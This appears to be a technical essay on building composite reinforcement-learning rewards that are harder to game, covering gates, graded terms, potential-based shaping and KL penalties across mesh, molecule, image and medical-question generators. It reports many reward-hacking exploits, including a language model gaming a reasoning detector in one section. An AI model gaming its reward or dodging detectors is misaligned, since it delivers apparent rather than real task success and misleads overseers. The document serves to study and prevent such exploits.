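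A developer can use the bad outputs from the first test to check how independent a held-out measure is. The developer runs the cube, the shredded surface and every other known exploit through the held-out measures and counts how many pass. This estimates the share of exploits that a check lets through, which is the figure that mattered in the calculation above. The estimate covers only known exploits, so the developer has to keep adding new ones to the set. In the crystal project of Prakash and colleagues, abstention stopped one exploit but made the next one possible, so a developer who repairs a reward should expect to run all the tests again.

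## How to design composite rewards that are harder to game

A developer who finds that a cube outscores a chair can change the reward or limit how far training optimizes it. Both approaches have drawbacks, and a change that prevents one exploit can allow another.

### Gates and graded terms

A gate suits a property that an output either has or lacks. For example, a CAD script either runs or fails, and good geometry can't make up for a file that won't open. But most mesh faults come in degrees, and Mesh-Pro's all-or-nothing gate gave no reward for removing only some of them. Training barely changed the share of broken meshes.

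For such faults, a graded term can keep rewarding improvement on both sides of a threshold. Kalyan, Anitescu and colleagues (2026), in *Dmsh*, train an agent that fills a flat outline with quads one at a time, working inwards from the boundary. If the unfilled region becomes too narrow, no good quad will fit. The reward therefore includes a factor based on $\rho$, the clearance at the current point divided by twice the local edge length:

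$$\phi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho \ge 1 \\ \rho & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho < 1 \\ 0.3\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The factor drops from 0.5 to 0.15 at the lower threshold, almost like a gate. Below that threshold, a clearance of 0.4 still scores higher than one of 0.3, so the agent can learn from the difference between two bad outcomes. The drawback of grading is that bad outputs still receive some reward, which can combine with high scores on other terms.

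Easy reward terms are safer if they count only when the output also satisfies the hard ones. For example, the GDPO experiments rewarded short solutions only if they were correct. However, the easy term then provides no signal until the model satisfies the hard one, and many more solutions exceeded the length limit under this rule.

### Rewarding only reliable measurements

A reward term should stop adding reward where its measurement stops being reliable. Prakash and colleagues did this by clipping the crystal's energy at the convex hull, which also removed any extra reward for real materials below the hull.

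Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, use a gate instead. Their system, DyRAMO, designs drug molecules whose properties come from learned predictors. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every property } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

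Here $v_i$ is how desirable the predicted value is, $w_i$ is its weight, and $s_i$ is the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in that predictor's training data. The threshold $\rho_i$ sets how similar a molecule must be for its prediction to count.

Choosing the thresholds is difficult because the predictors learned from different data. If all the thresholds are high, there may be no molecule that meets them all. DyRAMO therefore searches for thresholds by repeatedly choosing a set, running the generator, and scoring the result on how strict the thresholds are and on the average reward of the best 10% of molecules. With three properties, there were 512,000 possible sets, and each search tried 40.

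The test was to design molecules that block EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, while staying stable in the body and crossing cell membranes. The search settled on thresholds of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. Without the gate, the generator found molecules that had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With the gate, many designs contained a structure typical of those drugs.

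That resemblance is weak evidence, since the gate itself requires similarity to known molecules. DyRAMO also rediscovered gefitinib, an approved EGFR drug, after the researchers had removed such drugs from the predictors' training data, which is stronger evidence. Still, the new molecules' properties are predictions, not laboratory measurements.

The method also excludes anything very unfamiliar, even if it is good. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that similarity can mislead, because a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its activity sharply. When the reward combined 13 properties, most of the thresholds ended up low, so the gate offered less protection in the case with the most terms to exploit.

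### Two-sided terms and fixed tests

A reward that penalises only excess can encourage a model to produce too little, as the shrinking SVG code showed. *Optimization of a Triangular Delaunay Mesh Generator using Reinforcement Learning* (Thacher, Pan and Persson, 2025) penalises edges that are too short as well as too long. It scores an edge of length $\ell$, relative to a target of 1, as $1-|1-\ell|$, so edges of length 0.5 and 1.5 both score 0.5. Long edges can still lose more than short ones, since a tiny edge scores about 0 while an edge of length 3 scores −1. A logarithmic penalty, as in PostMesh's face-count term, treats halving and doubling equally. Both approaches need a sensible target, and a fixed edge length may be wrong for a thin chair leg.

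Kalyan and colleagues penalise elements whose area falls outside a permitted range. This penalty is especially important because their reward increases with each element placed. At 0.6 per element, 200 small elements add 120 before discounting and 100 larger ones add 60, while finishing the mesh adds only 10. Within the permitted range, the formula still favours smaller elements, though this is an inference and not an observed exploit.

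The output should also have no control over how it is tested. Rendering every SVG at a fixed resolution completely closed the tiny-viewBox exploit. Fixed conditions can still leave the same parts of every output unchecked, such as the underside that PostMesh's cameras never capture. A developer can choose new camera positions for each input and use the same ones for every output in the group, though this makes scores noisier from one input to the next.

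Some properties are too important to trade for gains in others. PostMesh protects fit to the input by dropping pairs in which the winner fits noticeably worse than a loser that passed the gates, however much better the winner's quad quality is. The filter reduces the training data, though, and the winner of a dropped pair still wins any of its other pairs that pass the filter.

When it is unclear whether an output is bad, the designer has to either penalize it or exempt it from updates. A penalty can discourage real discoveries, while an exemption creates a class of outputs that training never discourages, as happened with single-element crystals. Exemptions are safer when they depend on something the model can't change. A mesh developer can decide from the reference object whether open edges are acceptable, but a crystal generator controls which elements it uses, so it can drift into an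 exempt class.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding a generator at intermediate steps speeds up learning but allows it to collect the same bonus repeatedly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop to keep collecting a bonus meant to guide it there. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents this but can still change which course of action scores best.

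Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer assigns each state $s$, such as a partly built mesh, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, undoing a step costs exactly what the step earned. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

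$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount is the same for every policy from a given start, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

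*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the guarantee requires a potential that stays fixed during training. It also requires either an endless task or zero potential at the end of every episode. Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but the last state has no next step to do this, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee but gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. That paper's method therefore gives up the guarantee to learn faster.

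Narayanan and Persson (2026), in *Playing to Par*, use a potential to divide the flat outlines of mechanical parts into quads. Their agent starts with an empty outline and adds edges and points. In a regular grid, four edges meet at every interior point. Some outlines make irregular points unavoidable, and a theorem gives the lowest possible total irregularity for each outline, which the paper calls par. The potential is

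$$\Phi(s) = -\big(F + |I-\text{par}| + 8\max(0,\ 0.4-q)\big)$$

$F$ adds up how far each face is from having four sides, $I$ is the total irregularity, and $q$ is the quality of the worst corner among the finished quads. The reward for each move is

$$r = \frac{\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}{D_0} - \frac{0.1}{T_{max}} + b$$

where $D_0$ is the size of the starting defect (at least 1), $T_{max}$ is the move limit, and $b$ is 1 on the move that solves the mesh and 0 otherwise. A mesh counts as solved if every face is a quad, the irregularity equals par, and the worst corner has a quality of at least 0.1 after an automatic smoother has moved the points.

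The paper uses different quality thresholds for different purposes. The solve test uses 0.1, which corresponds to a rectangle about 20 times as long as it is wide, so it rejects only degenerate shapes. The final evaluation uses an engineering standard of 0.3, or about 6.5 times as long as wide. The potential uses 0.4, or almost 5 times as long as wide, which gives the agent an incentive to keep improving the shapes after the mesh has passed the other two thresholds.

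The strict guarantee doesn't apply here because the return keeps the final potential, which makes the potential part of the goal. For example, an outline with eight outward and four inward right-angled corners has a starting defect of 16 if an empty outline carries no quality penalty. Ignoring the small penalty for moves, a solved mesh with good corners earns 2, and a solved mesh with a corner quality of 0.1 earns 1.85. An all-quad mesh with good corners but an irregularity of 2 above par earns only about 0.88. This order seems right, and repeating a cycle of moves earns nothing because only the final mesh and the number of moves matter. Thacher and colleagues get the same protection by rewarding each change in the mesh's score, so the total equals the final score.

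On 96 unseen outlines, the agent produced an all-quad mesh every time, and on average 95.7 were usable and 90.2 reached par. With shaping alone, starting from a random network, the agent reached par on only 7 outlines after a million training steps, so the researchers first taught it to imitate solved examples. They acknowledge that the agent relies on the smoother in the solve test to repair its shapes.

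Potential-based shaping has limited use for most of the generators covered so far. If the reward scores only the finished output, a bonus with zero final potential is the same for every output in the group and cancels out of the advantage. Shaping also preserves the flaws of the original reward, so if a cube scored highest before shaping, it still will afterward.

### Limiting the optimiser

A KL penalty doesn't require the developer to foresee an exploit, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Its benefit can also be hard to confirm. In the CADENA experiments, an apparent gain from the penalty disappeared on the full test sets.

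*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It measures each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracting its average share on two other scores, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but 30% and 40% on the other two scores gets an uncertainty of 0.60. The penalty goes to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch.

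GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back indefinitely. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, which favours variety among good images without rewarding bad ones for being unusual.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. Higher is better throughout.

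| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | HPSv3 | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but HPSv3, a measure of human preference, still ended below its starting value. The run with an ordinary penalty did better on HPSv3 but had made much less progress on GenEval, so part of its advantage may come from having changed less. GARDO uses Aesthetic Score to decide which images to penalise, so that score isn't an independent check.

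An ordinary penalty can limit how much a model improves. In a counting test, the researchers trained models to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained with a strong penalty 9%, one trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

Using extra judges to choose where to apply the penalty also slowed learning less than adding them to the reward. A model trained on a reward weighted 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward learned to write legible text much more slowly.

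The gate still misses errors that all the judges share. Resetting the reference also removes any fixed limit on drift. In the earlier example, a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ let the odds of a cube rise by a factor of $e^2$. If training reached the optimum before each of five resets, the odds would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, the same as with a penalty five times weaker and no resets. When He and colleagues extended a text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

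### Sanity checks from driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight checks for hand-written rewards. It examines rewards from 19 papers, ten of them in detail. The right-hand column of the table below adapts the checks to meshes.

| Check | Question for a mesh reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a method, such as long quad strips, instead of the result? |
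| Preference order | Does a good chair score higher than a cube? |
| Risk tolerance | How often must an attempt at a chair succeed before it pays better than a safe box? |
| Learnable loopholes | If someone removes only the suspicious feature, does the reward fall? |
| Missing attributes | Does any term measure how the mesh bends at joints? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same loose fragment? |
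| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the weights on short runs of one algorithm? |
| Incomplete description | Are the weights, thresholds and camera positions published? |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation scored the crashing car higher.

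The risk check finds the crash rate at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have accepted a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculations show that the formulas are faulty, but not that trained cars drove this way.

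### Whether adding guards converges

Developers often train a model, find an exploit, add a guard against it and repeat. The designers of eight driving rewards told Knox and colleagues that they had all used some form of trial and error. The researchers suggest this may be why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. The crystal project also supports the approach, since its final reward produced far more new compounds than the version without the single-element guard.

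The argument against adding guards to a reward is that each one is another formula to exploit. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes this point about added reward components in general. Knox and colleagues add that a designer may tune a reward to suit one algorithm and short test runs, then use it for a longer run, where new exploits can appear.

Tarek and Beheshti tested the two penalties in their medical-question reward on small language models. A correct answer earned 1. To penalize answering without reasoning, they compared the model's reasoning with stock phrases such as "the answer is definitely" and, if the similarity passed a threshold, subtracted half the similarity score from the reward. The penalty for a long introduction had a weight of 0.3. They trained on 1,000 questions and used 200 for each test. MMLU-Pro covers a broader range of health topics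 than the training data.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

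The penalties clearly helped Qwen on both tests. For Llama, hacking fell on familiar questions but rose slightly on unfamiliar ones, possibly by chance. The same detectors determine both the penalties and the hacking rate, so a model that learned to avoid the stock phrases without reasoning any better would also appear to improve.

People also preferred the penalised Llama's answers to the original model's, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of fine-tuning. The paper's statistics are also inconsistent, because a preference of more than five to one among 150 judgments would give a chi-squared value of at least 27, not the reported 13.4.

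No proof shows that adding guards one by one converges, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. Unless the repaired reward ranks all policies as the designer would, some change in policy can still raise the reward while making outputs worse. The type of guard also matters. Fixing the SVG resolution closed one exploit completely, but exempting doubtful crystals made another possible. Convergence is most plausible when the model, training algorithm and length of run stay the same, and old guards may fail if any of these change.

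### Revising a three-term mesh reward

The weighted sum from the start, $0.4v+0.4q+0.2s$, combined validity, quad quality and shape match, and it preferred both the cube and the smoothed lump to the chair. One possible revision is

$$R = f\,\big[0.5s + h(s)\,(0.2v+0.3q)\big]$$

with

$$h(s)=\text{clip}\left(\frac{s-0.5}{0.4},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad f=\left(\min\left(\frac{F}{F_t},\frac{F_t}{F}\right)\right)^{1/4}$$

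Validity and quad quality now count only as far as the shape is right. The factor $f$ is 1 when the face count $F$ equals the target $F_t$, and it falls in both directions. For outputs at the target face count, the scores are:

| Output | $v$ | $q$ | $s$ | Original sum | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Cube | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
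| Smoothed lump | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Tangle of triangles | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The hard gate in the earlier example gave its highest reward to outputs that barely passed. Under the revised reward, the chair scores highest among compromises on the straight line between the lump and the chair. The revision also passes the risk check by a wider margin. If a failed attempt scores 0, trying to make the chair now has a higher expected reward than making a safe cube once attempts succeed 13% of the time. Under the original sum, no success rate was high enough to make the chair the better choice.

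The tangle's score rises because shape now has more weight. A designer who considers the tangle worse than the lump would need to change the weights again.

The formula needs several supporting rules, and each has a risk of its own.

| Change | Exploit it closes | Exploit or cost it may introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Scale validity and quads by shape match | Cubes and smoothed lumps | An output that fools the shape measure now gains on all three terms |
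| Set a two-sided face target from the reference | Shedding faces, or copying a dense input | Filler faces on flat panels, where quads are easy |
| Keep the reference's scale and choose new cameras for each input | Wrong sizes and permanently hidden sides | Noisier scores, and details too small for the cameras |
| Remove duplicate faces, then give zero only if no surface remains | Empty meshes and holes hidden by duplicates | Deleting a faulty part to improve validity |
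| Drop pairs in which the winner lacks a part that the loser has | Fusing or deleting parts | Fewer training pairs, and fake parts that satisfy the count |
| Allow open edges only where the reference has them | Closing or thickening a leaf or cape to avoid a penalty | Real holes next to those edges |

The face-count factor strongly discourages removing faces but doesn't rule it out. Halving the chair's faces multiplies its reward by 0.84, so if the other scores stay the same, the total reward increases only if quad quality rises from 0.5 to more than 0.99. On an object where coarser faces also improve validity, a smaller rise in quad quality would be enough.

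The revised reward still can't distinguish the chair whose quads run the right way across the joints from the one whose quads run the wrong way. Telling them apart would require a new measurement, such as how badly the surface distorts when a test program bends each joint.
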